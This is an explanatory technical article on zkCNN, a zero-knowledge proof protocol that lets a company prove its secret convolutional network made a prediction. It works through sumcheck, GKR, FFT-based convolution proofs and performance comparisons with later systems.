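# zkCNN: zero-knowledge proofs of convolutional neural network predictions and accuracy

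## What problem does zkCNN address, and which proof techniques does it build on?

zkCNN is a cryptographic protocol for companies that sell predictions from an image classifier and want to keep the classifier secret. A customer of such a company sends a picture, gets back a label and pays for it. The company may have promised a large, accurate model and run a small, cheap one instead, and the label alone does not give the swap away. Publishing the model would let customers rerun it, but it would also hand them the thing the company sells.

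In *zkCNN*, published at the computer security conference CCS, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) showed how the company can attach a proof to its answer. The protocol covers convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common kind of image model. It can prove that a particular prediction came from the secret network and that the network reaches a stated accuracy on a public dataset. The accuracy proof is useful to customers because a proof of one prediction only ties the answer to some fixed set of weights, which may be poor. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call these tasks verifiable inference and verifiable testing. They distinguish both from verifiable training, which concerns how a model got its weights and which zkCNN does not attempt.

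The best measurements of such swaps come from language models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term model substitution for when a provider bills for one model but runs another, typically to save computing costs. The replacement may be a smaller model from the same family, or the same model with its numbers stored less precisely. Cai and colleagues tried to detect substitutions using only the models' answers. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its lower-precision version, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself revealed its family at best. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

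In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Of 24 model endpoints they tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that the fingerprints are probabilistic. A mismatch also does not show what the reseller intended.

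Partial substitution is harder still to detect. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a provider can save money by swapping the model on only a small share of requests, which leaves little for a statistical test to find. Attaching a proof to each answer removes the need for such a test, because an answer from the wrong model has no valid proof, even if the right model produced all the others.

### The network and its arithmetic

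A CNN takes a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a kernel, often three by three, slides over the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the products to get one number in the output grid. A layer usually has many kernels, so its output is a stack of grids, each called a channel. After the convolution, a function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids; max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest number in each small block. The layers towards the end are fully connected, which means every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. VGG16, the large network for which Liu and colleagues report their main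 results, has 16 layers and about 15 million parameters.

These weights are real numbers, but the proof works in a finite field, here the integers modulo a large prime, so quantisation replaces each real number with a small integer. The usual method has two settings, a scale and a zero point, and a stored integer q represents scale × (q − zero point). With a scale of 0.05 and a zero point of 128, a weight of 0.37 becomes 135, which represents 0.35. The zkCNN team's released code, TAMUCrypto's *zkCNN*, computes both settings from the data in each layer. The protocol therefore proves a statement about the quantised network, including its rounding. The prime must be large enough that no intermediate total wraps around.

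### What the proof has to guarantee

The company is called the prover and the customer the verifier. Before it answers any queries, the prover publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short value that fixes them without revealing them. *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) gives the two properties that make this work. A commitment is binding if nobody can open it to two different values, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the value inside. The paper's example is a bank that publishes a commitment to its credit-scoring model, possibly after an auditor has certified the model. Each applicant can then check that the committed model made the decision.

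The proof must also be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. According to Fiore (2024), soundness and the commitment's binding property together let the verifier detect a tampered computation, while zero knowledge and the commitment's hiding property together keep the model private.

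Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that proof systems for CNNs have kept the weights private but revealed the whole architecture, including the number and order of the layers and the sizes of the kernels. The prediction is also public, and a proof does not stop a customer from learning about the model by collecting many predictions.

### Multilinear extensions

Most of the work in zkCNN rests on one trick, which is to turn a table of numbers into a polynomial and then check the polynomial at a random point. Take the table 1, 2, 3, 4, and give its entries the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its multilinear extension is the unique polynomial that has degree at most one in each variable and agrees with the table at every 0/1 address. Here that polynomial is

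g(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂.

For a table V with n-bit addresses, the general formula is

Ṽ(r) = Σ V(b) · Π (rᵢbᵢ + (1 − rᵢ)(1 − bᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all 0/1 addresses b and the product over the n positions. If r is itself an address, the product equals 1 for b = r and 0 for every other b, so the formula returns the table entry. Elsewhere it mixes all the entries. Modulo 17, the point (5, 3) gives the four entries the weights 8, 5, 7 and 15. The weighted total is 8 + 10 + 21 + 60 = 99, which leaves 14 on division by 17, and 1 + 2·5 + 3 is indeed 14.

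The mixing makes random checks effective. Suppose someone changes the last entry from 4 to 5. A verifier who looks up one random entry of the table has a one in four chance of noticing. But the change also adds the term x₁x₂ to the polynomial, and this term is zero only where x₁ or x₂ is zero. The old and new polynomials therefore differ at 256 of the 289 points modulo 17, so checking one random point exposes the change about 89% of the time. With a prime of realistic size, the chance of missing it is negligible.

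### One sumcheck by hand

The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over all 0/1 inputs without adding up the values. For example, the prover might claim that the four values of g from above add up to 10 modulo 17.

The prover first sums over x₂, keeping x₁ as a variable X, and sends the result, (1 + 2X) + (2 + 2X) = 3 + 4X. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, 3 + 7 = 10. The verifier then draws a random challenge, say 5, and computes 3 + 4·5 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17. This reduces the claim about four terms to a claim about two, g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.

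Now the prover sends g(5, X), which is 11 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 12, which sum to 23, again 6 modulo 17. The verifier draws the challenge 3, so the remaining claim is that g(5, 3) = 11 + 3 = 14. The verifier evaluates g at that point, finds 14 and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a sum of 11. The true message 3 + 4X would fail the first check because its two values add up to 10. The prover has to send a different line, such as 3 + 5X, whose values 3 and 8 add up to 11. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these meet only at X = 0. At the challenge 5, the false line gives 28, which is 11 modulo 17, while the true line gives 6. The prover must now defend another false claim. It can send 11 + 6X, which passes the next check because 11 + 17 is 11 modulo 17. At the challenge 3, this line gives 29, which is 12 modulo 17. The verifier computes g(5, 3)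 = 14 and rejects because the two values differ.

The cheat works only if one of the two challenges is the point where the false line crosses the true one. Each challenge has a 1 in 17 chance of being that point, so the total chance is at most 2/17. In general, the soundness error is at most the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) restates this bound, which holds only if the verifier checks the degree of every message. Without that check, a prover claiming 11 could send 4 + 4X − X¹⁶. Modulo 17, X¹⁶ equals 1 for every X except 0, so this polynomial passes the first check and still agrees with the true message at 16 of the 17 possible challenges.

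An error of 2/17 would be too high in practice, so proof systems use much larger fields. In *Understanding GKR*, Yaluhin finds that even a field of prime size 2³¹ − 1 is too small; the remedy is to draw the challenges from an extension field with about 2 × 10³⁷ elements. The verifier also saves work only when the tables are large. A table of a million entries needs 20 variables, so the verifier checks 20 short rounds instead of doing a million additions. *Sable* (2026) still uses multilinear extensions and sumchecks to prove the outputs of large language models.

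### From one sum to a whole computation

A neural network performs a long series of calculations, and the verifier knows only the input and the output. Suppose the computation is written as a layered arithmetic circuit, in which every gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer before. The verifier could ask for the two inputs of the output gate, then for the inputs of the gates that produced them, and so on back to the start. Jin (2024) explains in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* that this fails because the number of values to ask for doubles with every layer, so a circuit 20 layers deep would need about a million. Following one randomly chosen input at each gate requires few values, but a single false gate may then be caught in only about one run in a million.

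The GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2008, avoids both problems by working with each layer's multilinear extension. Number the layers from the output (layer 0) back to the input, and let Ṽᵢ be the extension of the values in layer i. Then

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ [ add(z, x, y) · (Ṽᵢ₊₁(x) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(y)) + mult(z, x, y) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(x) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(y) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gate addresses x and y in layer i + 1. At 0/1 addresses, add(z, x, y) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates x and y, and 0 otherwise; mult does the same for multiplication. The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 inputs, which is exactly what a sumcheck can handle. The protocol runs as follows:

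1. The prover sends the claimed output. The verifier picks a random point and evaluates the output's extension there.
2. The two run a sumcheck on the equation for layer 0. To finish it, the verifier needs the bracketed expression at a random pair of points u and v. The add and mult parts depend only on the public wiring, so the verifier can compute them alone. The prover supplies the two missing values, Ṽ₁(u) and Ṽ₁(v).
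3. One claim has now become two. To keep them from multiplying, the verifier draws random numbers α and β and merges the pair into a single claim about αṼ₁(u) + βṼ₁(v).
4. A sumcheck on the merged claim leads to layer 2, and the same steps repeat until only claims about the input layer are left.

A prover who lies about the output must therefore, except with tiny probability, also lie about the next layer, and so on down to the input, where the verifier can check the claim against known data. Neural networks suit this procedure because they are already layered. According to Peng and colleagues, SafetyNets (2017) used it to check neural networks run on untrusted servers. SafetyNets did not provide zero knowledge, which was unnecessary because the customer supplied the model.

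The last step is difficult in zkCNN's setting because the input layer contains the secret weights as well as the picture. A polynomial commitment solves this problem. The prover commits in advance to the multilinear extension of its weights. After the sumchecks produce a random point, the prover states the extension's value there and adds a short proof that this value matches the commitment. The verifier checks the value against the last claim of the GKR protocol without seeing the weights. Because the prover commits before the random challenges, it cannot choose weights to suit them. *FairZK* (2025), a system for proving that a secret model is fair, combines GKR with a polynomial commitment in the same way. Adding the commitment makes soundness slightly weaker. A sumcheck alone is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the combined protocol assumes that the prover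 cannot break the commitment.

The sumcheck messages would still leak information about the secret values. In the worked example, the message 3 + 4X equals 3 at X = 0, so the verifier learns that the first two table entries add up to 3. If those entries were weights, this would reveal part of the secret. To prevent this, the prover masks the polynomial with a random one. The prover commits to the mask and states its sum, the verifier picks a random multiplier ρ, and the two run the sumcheck on the original polynomial plus ρ times the mask. The released zkCNN code does not yet include the complete zero-knowledge property, so running it as is gives a weaker guarantee than the paper describes.

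### Fast proofs for general circuits, and why they were not enough

For years, GKR's main weakness was the prover's workload. For a layer with S gates, the sumcheck runs over S² pairs of gates. Only about S of those pairs are connected by a wire, and later work used this to reduce the prover's work to the order of S log S. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Libra*, removed the remaining logarithm. They split each sumcheck in two, one over x and one over y, and had the prover keep a table that halves in length after every round. The work is then proportional to S + S/2 + S/4 and so on, which stays below 2S. On a test computation of 511 SHA-256 hashes, they measured a proving time of 201 seconds, against 360 to 3,199 seconds for six other systems. Their mask for the zero-knowledge step also takes little computation, because it uses only a few random coefficients per variable instead of a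 random polynomial as large as the original.

By 2019 there was a prover whose work grew only in proportion to the size of the circuit, but CNNs need very large circuits. A convolutional layer with three-by-three kernels and 512 channels in and out, a size that occurs in VGG16, needs about 2.4 million multiplications for every position on its output grid. The wiring is also awkward, and Balbás and colleagues put the circuit for one convolution over an n × n grid at up to the order of n³ gates. ReLU and max pooling add more gates, because a circuit that can only add and multiply cannot directly test whether a number is negative and must first split it into bits. In the summary of the conference talk on *zkCNN* (2021), Liu acknowledged that linear-time provers existed but still judged it impractical to compile a large CNN directly into a circuit. Liu, Xie and Zhang therefore kept GKR's progression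 from output to input and replaced its most computationally demanding part with a sumcheck designed for convolutions.

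## How does zkCNN prove that a prediction is correct?

The company commits to its quantised weights once, before it takes any queries. When a picture arrives, the company runs the network and keeps every intermediate number. It also commits to the bits of certain numbers, which the ReLU and pooling layers will need. The verifier draws the first random challenge only after the company has made these commitments.

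As in GKR, the proof works backward from the published result, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input. Layers with weights also produce a claim about those weights, which is checked against the commitment at the end.

Fully connected layers are the simplest case. The output y is a weight matrix W times the input vector h, so

ỹ(r) = Σ W̃(r, k) · h̃(k),

where the sum runs over all 0/1 addresses k. One sumcheck ends at a random point s with two values, W̃(r, s) and h̃(s). The commitment will settle W̃(r, s), and h̃(s) becomes the claim for the layer before. Balbás and colleagues trace this check to a 2013 paper by Justin Thaler. Convolutional layers need more preparation.

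### Convolution as polynomial multiplication

Take a row of two numbers, (1, 2), and a kernel (1, 3). With the kernel lying exactly on the row, the layer outputs 1·1 + 2·3 = 7. Now reverse the kernel to (3, 1) and use both lists as the coefficients of polynomials:

(1 + 2x)(3 + x) = 3 + 7x + 2x².

The 7 is the coefficient of x. The 3 and the 2 come from positions where the kernel hangs over the edge of the row. The reversal is necessary because CNN layers slide the kernel unflipped, while the mathematical definition of convolution flips it, over both axes in two dimensions. Gregory Gundersen's *From Convolution to Neural Network* (2017) works through a small example of this flip.

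Read row by row, a three-by-three picture with entries p₀ to p₈ becomes the polynomial p₀ + p₁x + … + p₈x⁸. Reversed, a kernel with a, b in its top row and c, d below becomes d + cx + bx³ + ax⁴. It has no x² term because the kernel's rows are one entry shorter than the picture's. In the product of the two polynomials, the coefficient of x⁴ is ap₀ + bp₁ + cp₃ + dp₄, which is the layer's top left output. The other three outputs are the coefficients of x⁵, x⁷ and x⁸. Balbás and colleagues point out that zkCNN has to pad each kernel with zeros to the size of the input. On a 32-by-32 grid, a kernel with nine weights takes up 1,024 places.

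Two polynomials are easy to multiply if one knows their values at enough points, since the values simply multiply point by point. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) converts coefficients into values, and the inverse FFT converts them back. Meckler and Spadavecchia (2022), in *Multiplying polynomials*, put the cost of the whole multiplication at the order of n log n steps. The points are the powers of a root of unity, a number ω whose m-th power is 1. Modulo 17, the number 4 works for m = 4, because its powers are 1, 4, 16 and 13 and then 1 again. Here is the example in this form:

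| Point | 1 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2x | 3 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 + x | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Product | 12 | 12 | 15 | 7 |

The inverse FFT turns (12, 12, 15, 7) back into the coefficients 3, 7, 2 and 0. For example, the constant term is the sum of the four values divided by 4. The sum is 46, which is 12 modulo 17. Dividing by 4 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 13, so the constant term is 12 × 13 = 156, which is 3 modulo 17.

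A proof of the convolution therefore consists of proofs for the inverse transform, the entry-by-entry product and the forward transforms, in that order, which is the reverse of the computation. The product is an ordinary layer of multiplication gates, which GKR proves efficiently. With several input channels, the prover can add up the products before the inverse transform, because the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. The protocol still needs an efficient way to prove an FFT.

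### One sumcheck for the whole transform

zkCNN treats an FFT as a single matrix–vector product, a = Fc, where c holds the coefficients, a holds the values, and the entry of F in row j and column k is ω^(jk). This avoids checking the FFT as a circuit of about log m layers with m gates each.

Checking such a product can take less work than computing it. ARPA Network's *Demonstrating the Accuracy of an AI Model through Zero-Knowledge Proof* (2025), a walk-through of zkCNN, illustrates this with a 1979 test by Rūsiņš Freivalds. The test checks whether AB = C for three n × n matrices by comparing A(Bv) with Cv for a random vector v. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB in the usual way takes n³.

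In zkCNN, the verifier's claim about a at a random point r plays a similar part. It satisfies

ã(r) = Σ F̃(r, k) · c̃(k),

and a sumcheck over k can prove this. The prover needs the m numbers F̃(r, k) for it, and the obvious way to get them is to mix all m² entries of the matrix. The structure of F provides a shortcut. Write the row number j in binary. Then ω^(jk) is a product with one factor for each bit of j. If the bit worth 2^i is 1, the factor is ω^(2^i·k), and if the bit is 0, the factor is 1. The multilinear extension replaces each of these choices with a mixture:

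F̃(r, k) = Π [ (1 − rᵢ) + rᵢ · ω^(2^i·k) ],

with i running from 0 to log₂ m − 1.

In the small example, let r₁ = 5 and r₀ = 3. The factor for i = 1 is −4 + 5·16^k, which modulo 17 is 1 for even k and 8 for odd k. The factor for i = 0 is −2 + 3·4^k, which takes the values 1, 10, 12 and 3. The products of the two factors are 1, 12, 12 and 7. Weighting the coefficients of 1 + 2x, padded to (1, 2, 0, 0), by these products gives 1·1 + 12·2 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. The other side of the equation is the extension of (3, 9, 16, 10) at the same point. Its four weights are 8, 5, 7 and 15, so the total is 8·3 + 5·9 + 7·16 + 15·10 = 331, which is also 8 modulo 17.

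The prover saves work because factor i has only m/2^i distinct values, since the powers of ω^(2^i) repeat after that many steps. The prover starts with the factor that has two values, multiplies in the one with four, then the one with eight, and so on up to m. At each stage, the table of partial products has one entry per distinct value, so building all the tables takes 2 + 4 + … + m steps, which is less than 2m. The sumcheck also takes a number of steps proportional to m, while the FFT takes on the order of m log m.

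The sumcheck ends at a random point s. The claim about c̃(s) passes to the preceding step, but the verifier also needs F̃(r, s). The product formula can't supply this value because it holds only for actual column numbers k, and s is not one of them. Computing the value directly would take the verifier about m steps. Balbás and colleagues note that the verifier can instead outsource the calculation to the prover, but this makes the proof longer.

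In the doubling construction, each table comes from one half its length, with one new factor multiplied in, so a sumcheck can reduce a claim about the longer table to a claim about the shorter one. The verifier can compute the new factor's contribution from a short formula. There are log m tables, and each sumcheck has at most log m rounds, so the number of rounds grows as log² m. A transform with 65,536 values needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 rounds. For a layer with c input channels, d output channels and an n × n grid, Balbás and colleagues report that zkCNN's verifier time and proof size are on the order of log²(n²cd), and its prover time is on the order of n²cd.

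### What "faster than computing" means

The abstract of *zkCNN* describes the prover's time for FFTs and convolutions as asymptotically faster than computing the result. This claim covers only the additional work for the proof, which grows on the order of m, while the work for an FFT grows on the order of m log m. The prover must still compute the convolution first. ARPA Network's title is misleading because it omits "asymptotically" and applies the claim to the accuracy of a whole model.

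The comparison also assumes that the FFT is the best way to compute the convolution, which is often not true for a three-by-three kernel. Sliding the kernel directly takes nine multiplications per output, however large the picture is, so the work also grows only in proportion to the picture. A step of the proof can also take longer than a step of the prediction, because a quantised network can run on small integers, while the proof does its arithmetic in a field whose elements are about 256 bits long. The result therefore does not mean that a company can prove a prediction in less time than it takes to make one. It is still remarkable for a proof system, since provers for general circuits take at least as many steps as the circuit has gates.

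### ReLU and rescaling

A convolution produces sums much larger than its inputs. The network scales these sums down before the next layer, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Both operations are awkward in a finite field, where "negative" has no built-in meaning. For example, −3 and 14 are the same number modulo 17.

The solution is to have the prover supply the bits of each number as extra inputs and to check that they are right. Balbás and colleagues report that zkCNN does this for both ReLU and max pooling. *zkComposer* (2026), a later system for machine-learning proofs, calls such inputs advice values. Systems arrange the bits differently, and the equations below show a common form of the checks, not copied from zkCNN.

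Let v be the total, σ its sign bit (1 for negative), and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on the bits of its absolute value. Let y be the output after ReLU and after division by 2^R, rounded down. The checks are:

- b(1 − b) = 0 for every bit b, including σ. Only 0 and 1 satisfy this.
- v = (1 − 2σ)(b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + …), so the bits rebuild the number.
- y = (1 − σ)(b_R + 2b_(R+1) + 4b_(R+2) + …), so the sign bit decides between the scaled value and zero.

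For example, 45 is 101101 in binary. With R = 3, removing the last three bits leaves 101, so the output is 5. For −45 the bits are the same, but the output is 0 because σ = 1. If the scales of the two layers do not differ by a power of two, rescaling also requires multiplying by a constant.

The number of bits has to be limited, or a dishonest prover could pass off a negative total as positive. Suppose the field is the integers modulo 17 and the total is −3, which is represented by 14. To get this total through ReLU with σ = 0, the prover needs bits that add up to 14. This is impossible with three bits, which reach only 7, but with four the prover could submit 1110, pass every check and turn −3 into 14. The real protocol avoids this problem because its prime is far larger than any total in the network, which leaves a wide gap between the small positive numbers and the field elements that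 represent negative ones.

A layer may have millions of bits, so the verifier checks them together. *Sable* uses a general method called the zerocheck, which multiplies each value of b(1 − b) by a weight that depends on a random point, then uses a sumcheck to prove that the weighted total is zero. The weights are needed because errors could cancel in a plain sum. If even one term is wrong, the weighted total is zero with probability at most n divided by the field size, where n is the number of address bits (20 for a million terms).

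The proof uses the same equations to work backwards through the layer. The verifier starts with a claim about y, and a sumcheck on the equation for y reduces it to claims about the bits, which the verifier can check using the commitment. The prover then states the value of ṽ at a fresh random point, and a sumcheck on the equation for v checks this value against the bits. The proof of the convolution starts from this claim about ṽ. If the bits describe different totals from the ones the convolution produced, the claim is almost certainly false.

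### Max pooling

Max pooling uses bits to compare entries. For a window with the entries 3, 9, 4 and 7, the prover supplies the maximum, 9, and the bits of the four differences 9 − 3, 9 − 9, 9 − 4 and 9 − 7, which are 6, 0, 5 and 2. Each difference fits in three bits without a sign bit, so rebuilding the differences from their bits proves that none of them is negative, and so no entry exceeds 9.

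This check alone would accept a maximum that is too high. If the claimed maximum were 10, the differences would be 7, 1, 6 and 3, which would all pass. Another equation therefore requires the product of the differences to be zero. The correct maximum, 9, gives 6·0·5·2 = 0, but 10 gives 7·1·6·3 = 126. In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the claimed maximum must equal one of the entries. A claim of 7 fails the bit check, because 7 − 9 is negative and has no three-bit form. The bit comparison can also prove the final label, by showing that no other class has a higher score than the predicted one.

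These bits add to the prover's work. The convolutional layers of a VGG16 for 32-by-32 pictures produce 276,480 numbers. At 20 bits each, that makes about 5.5 million bits, more than a third of the number of weights. Unlike the weights, the bits change with every picture, so the prover has to commit to new ones for each prediction.

### Opening the commitment

By the time the proof reaches the picture, the verifier has collected claims about the weights of every layer, each at a different random point. The verifier knows the picture and can check the last claim about it directly. For the weights, one more sumcheck merges the claims. If there are values W̃(r₁), W̃(r₂) and so on to settle, the verifier draws random multipliers αᵢ, and the prover shows that

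Σ αᵢ W̃(rᵢ) = Σ [ Σ αᵢ I(rᵢ, k) ] · W̃(k),

where the outer sum on the right runs over all 0/1 addresses k, and I(rᵢ, k) is the weight that entry k has in the extension at rᵢ. This leaves a single claim about W̃ at a single point. Balbás and colleagues generalise this step from earlier work on GKR.

The prover then opens the commitment at that point. The released *zkCNN* code uses Hyrax, a scheme that Riad Wahby and colleagues published in 2018, on the elliptic curve BLS12-381. Hyrax arranges the committed entries in a square matrix and commits to each row. A table of 2²⁴ entries, large enough for the 15 million weights of VGG16, becomes a matrix with 4,096 rows. Multiplying the matrix by one vector on the left and another on the right, both determined by the point, gives the extension's value there. The verifier uses the left vector to combine the 4,096 row commitments into a commitment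 to a single row. The prover then proves that this row times the right vector equals the claimed value.

If the value matches, the verifier accepts. The field is so large that even 10,000 sumcheck rounds with polynomials of degree three would add less than 2⁻²³⁹ to the chance of error. The two parties do not need to be online at the same time. The verifier sends only random numbers, so the prover can derive them from a hash of all the earlier messages and send the finished proof as a file. This standard method is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

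### Hiding the weights, and the state of the code

Masking the sumcheck messages stops only part of the leak, because the prover also reveals values such as ṽ(t) between layers, and each one gives the verifier an equation about hidden numbers. Balbás and colleagues, who obtain zero knowledge "similarly to zkCNN", use the remedies for both leaks from the Libra system of Xie and colleagues.

The prover masks the values between layers by adding to each extension a random term that is zero at every 0/1 address. For example, the table 1, 2, 3, 4 has the extension 1 + 2x₁ + x₂, to which the prover adds R·x₁(1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₂), where R is a secret random number. The table stays the same because the new term is zero when x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1. At the point (5, 3), the product after R is 120, which is 1 modulo 17, so the value changes from 14 to 14 + R, which looks random to a verifier who does not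 know R. Libra uses a somewhat larger mask because the verifier sees each extension at more than one point. The opening of the commitment must also be zero-knowledge, or the last step would reveal a value that the earlier steps had hidden.

The code that Liu and colleagues released still lacks some of this protection, so anyone who used it to sell predictions would risk leaking information about the weights. The code contains LeNet-5, a small network for tasks such as reading digits, and the larger VGG11 and VGG16, with ready-made demonstrations for LeNet-5 and VGG11. It loads a single picture and duplicates it if the user asks for more. This is enough to measure how the resources needed grow with the number of pictures, but testing accuracy on different pictures requires changing the loading code.

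The code also ignores the file meant to hold fixed quantisation settings. A company that could choose new settings for each picture would have some influence over the rounding, and so over close decisions between two labels. The commitment would have to cover the settings as well as the weights to bind the company to one classifier.

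## How fast is zkCNN, and how do later systems compare?

In the published version of *zkCNN*, proving one VGG16 prediction takes 88.3 seconds. The proof is 341 kilobytes long, and the verifier checks it in 59.3 milliseconds. The preprint, from May 2021, reported 163 seconds, 230 kilobytes and 172 milliseconds. Over the next six months, Liu and colleagues nearly halved the proving time and cut the checking time by about two thirds, but the proof grew by almost half.

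The name VGG16 covers networks of very different sizes. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman designed the original for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and it has about 138 million parameters. The version with 15 million parameters is for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes. *Artemis* (2024), which presents a later proof system, reports 627.9 million arithmetic operations per prediction for a network of this kind. The work of proving a convolution grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions in the image, and a 224-by-224 grid has 49 times as many as a 32-by-32 one, so a proof for a full-size photograph should take much longer than 88 seconds.

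### The systems zkCNN replaced

Liu and colleagues compared zkCNN with two earlier systems, ZEN and vCNN. Both turn the network into a long list of equations for a general-purpose proof system, and proving time grows with the length of the list. According to Balbás and colleagues, ZEN shortens the list with a quantisation method designed for this purpose, while vCNN uses one type of equation for convolutions and another for ReLU and pooling.

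On LeNet-5 with CIFAR-10 pictures, zkCNN was 213 times faster than ZEN. The better-known figure, 1,264 times faster than vCNN on VGG16, is an estimate, a detail given in Liu's summary of the conference talk on *zkCNN* but not in the abstract. Since zkCNN took 88.3 seconds, that figure implies about 31 hours for vCNN. Peng and colleagues instead list 8 hours for vCNN on a quad-core Intel i5, which would make zkCNN about 326 times faster. The two figures may refer to different machines or versions of the network, so the exact factor is uncertain. Either way, zkCNN cut proving time from many hours to less than two minutes. Checking the proof also became much faster than with vCNN, which took 19.4 seconds according to Peng and colleagues.

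### Convolution as a matrix product

Two years later, Balbás and colleagues pointed out that zkCNN wastes work on convolutions by requiring three separate proofs for each one and by padding small kernels.

Their alternative does without the FFT. Take the three-by-three picture with entries p₀ to p₈ again, and the kernel with a, b in its top row and c, d below. For each position of the kernel, write the four picture entries beneath it as one row of a matrix:

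| Output | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | p₀ | p₁ | p₃ | p₄ |
| Top right | p₁ | p₂ | p₄ | p₅ |
| Bottom left | p₃ | p₄ | p₆ | p₇ |
| Bottom right | p₄ | p₅ | p₇ | p₈ |

Multiplying this matrix by the column (a, b, c, d) gives all four outputs, and the first is ap₀ + bp₁ + cp₃ + dp₄, as before. The convolution is now an ordinary matrix product, so the sumcheck for fully connected layers can prove it. If a layer has many output channels, its kernels become side-by-side columns that share the same picture matrix. The same sumcheck also covers the sum over the input channels.

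The disadvantage is that the matrix repeats the picture's entries. With a three-by-three kernel, most of them appear nine times, and the prover needs a second sumcheck to show that it copied them correctly.

In their conference slides, Balbás and colleagues set the two provers' costs side by side. Let c and d be the numbers of input and output channels, |X| and |Y| the numbers of positions on one input and one output grid, and |W| the number of weights in one kernel. The costs are then on the order of

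zkCNN: c · d · |X|

Matrix method: c · |W| · (|Y| + d).

For 64 input channels, 64 output channels, 32-by-32 grids and three-by-three kernels, the first formula gives 64 · 64 · 1,024, or about 4.2 million. The second gives 64 · 9 · (1,024 + 64), or about 0.63 million, 6.7 times smaller.

Both formulas leave out constant factors, which can outweigh everything else. With a single channel, a 256-by-256 input and a four-by-four kernel, zkCNN's formula gives about 65,000 and the matrix method's gives about a million. zkCNN's figure is 16 times smaller, yet the matrix method was five times faster in the benchmarks.

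Balbás and colleagues ran those benchmarks on a single thread of a 3 GHz Xeon processor. Their prover took 98 milliseconds for the 256-by-256 input and 1.3 milliseconds for a 32-by-32 one. Their proofs were 0.64 to 1.4 kilobytes, about eight times shorter than zkCNN's 5.6 to 8.4 kilobytes. zkCNN remained faster for large kernels, which makes sense because a 128-by-128 kernel can require thousands of copies of a picture entry.

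These comparisons all use one channel, while the layers of VGG16 have up to 512. Balbás and colleagues expected their advantage to grow with the number of channels, but they had no multi-channel timings for zkCNN. Their proving time hardly changed when they increased the number of output channels from 1 to 128.

The benchmarks also exclude the polynomial commitment. For the 256-by-256 example, committing took another 191 milliseconds and opening the commitment took 400, together six times as long as the sumcheck. Balbás and colleagues attribute about two thirds of zkCNN's total proving time to the sumchecks and one third to the commitment, so making every sumcheck five times faster would make the whole proof only about twice as fast. They also timed the convolutions of a complete VGG11, but without the activation layers, which need the bits described in the previous section.

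### Later proofs of VGG16

The matrix method still does extra work for the repeated entries, which appears in its formula as the product of |W| and |Y|. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes this product. Its prover's work for a multi-channel convolution grows only with the total number of inputs, outputs and weights. The 64-channel layer above has 65,536 inputs, 65,536 outputs and 36,864 weights, or about 0.17 million numbers. No prover can do much better, because it has to read the data at least once.

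VerfCNN proves a VGG-16 prediction in 12.6 seconds, which Qu and colleagues report is 6.7 times faster than zkCNN. They also report that proving takes only ten times as long as plain inference on a CPU. That second figure probably depends on a slow baseline, since it implies that plain inference took about 1.3 seconds. An optimised library on a modern processor should perform 628 million operations in well under a tenth of a second, and proving would then take more than a hundred times as long as inference.

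Such ratios are imprecise elsewhere too. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the IT company noze, discusses a 2026 paper that puts the overhead of zkCNN's approach on a small network at a factor of about 1,000. But the paper's timings, 0.6 seconds for the proof and 0.008 seconds for the prediction, give a factor of 75.

*zkComposer* leaves zkCNN's mathematics unchanged but splits the network into blocks and proves them all at the same time. The prover commits to the values at each boundary, and neighbouring proofs use the same commitment, so the prover cannot end one block with one set of numbers and start the next with another. On a machine with 192 cores, the original zkCNN took 67.0 seconds for VGG16, and five parallel proofs took 20.6 seconds. The total proof size tripled to about 1 megabyte, and peak memory rose from 9.6 to 17.1 gigabytes.

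This rerun is the best available check on the 2021 results. The proof was 345 kilobytes, almost exactly the published size. Proving was not much faster than in 2021 despite the 192 cores. *zkComposer* explains that more cores help so little because only a limited part of the work in a single large proof can run in parallel.

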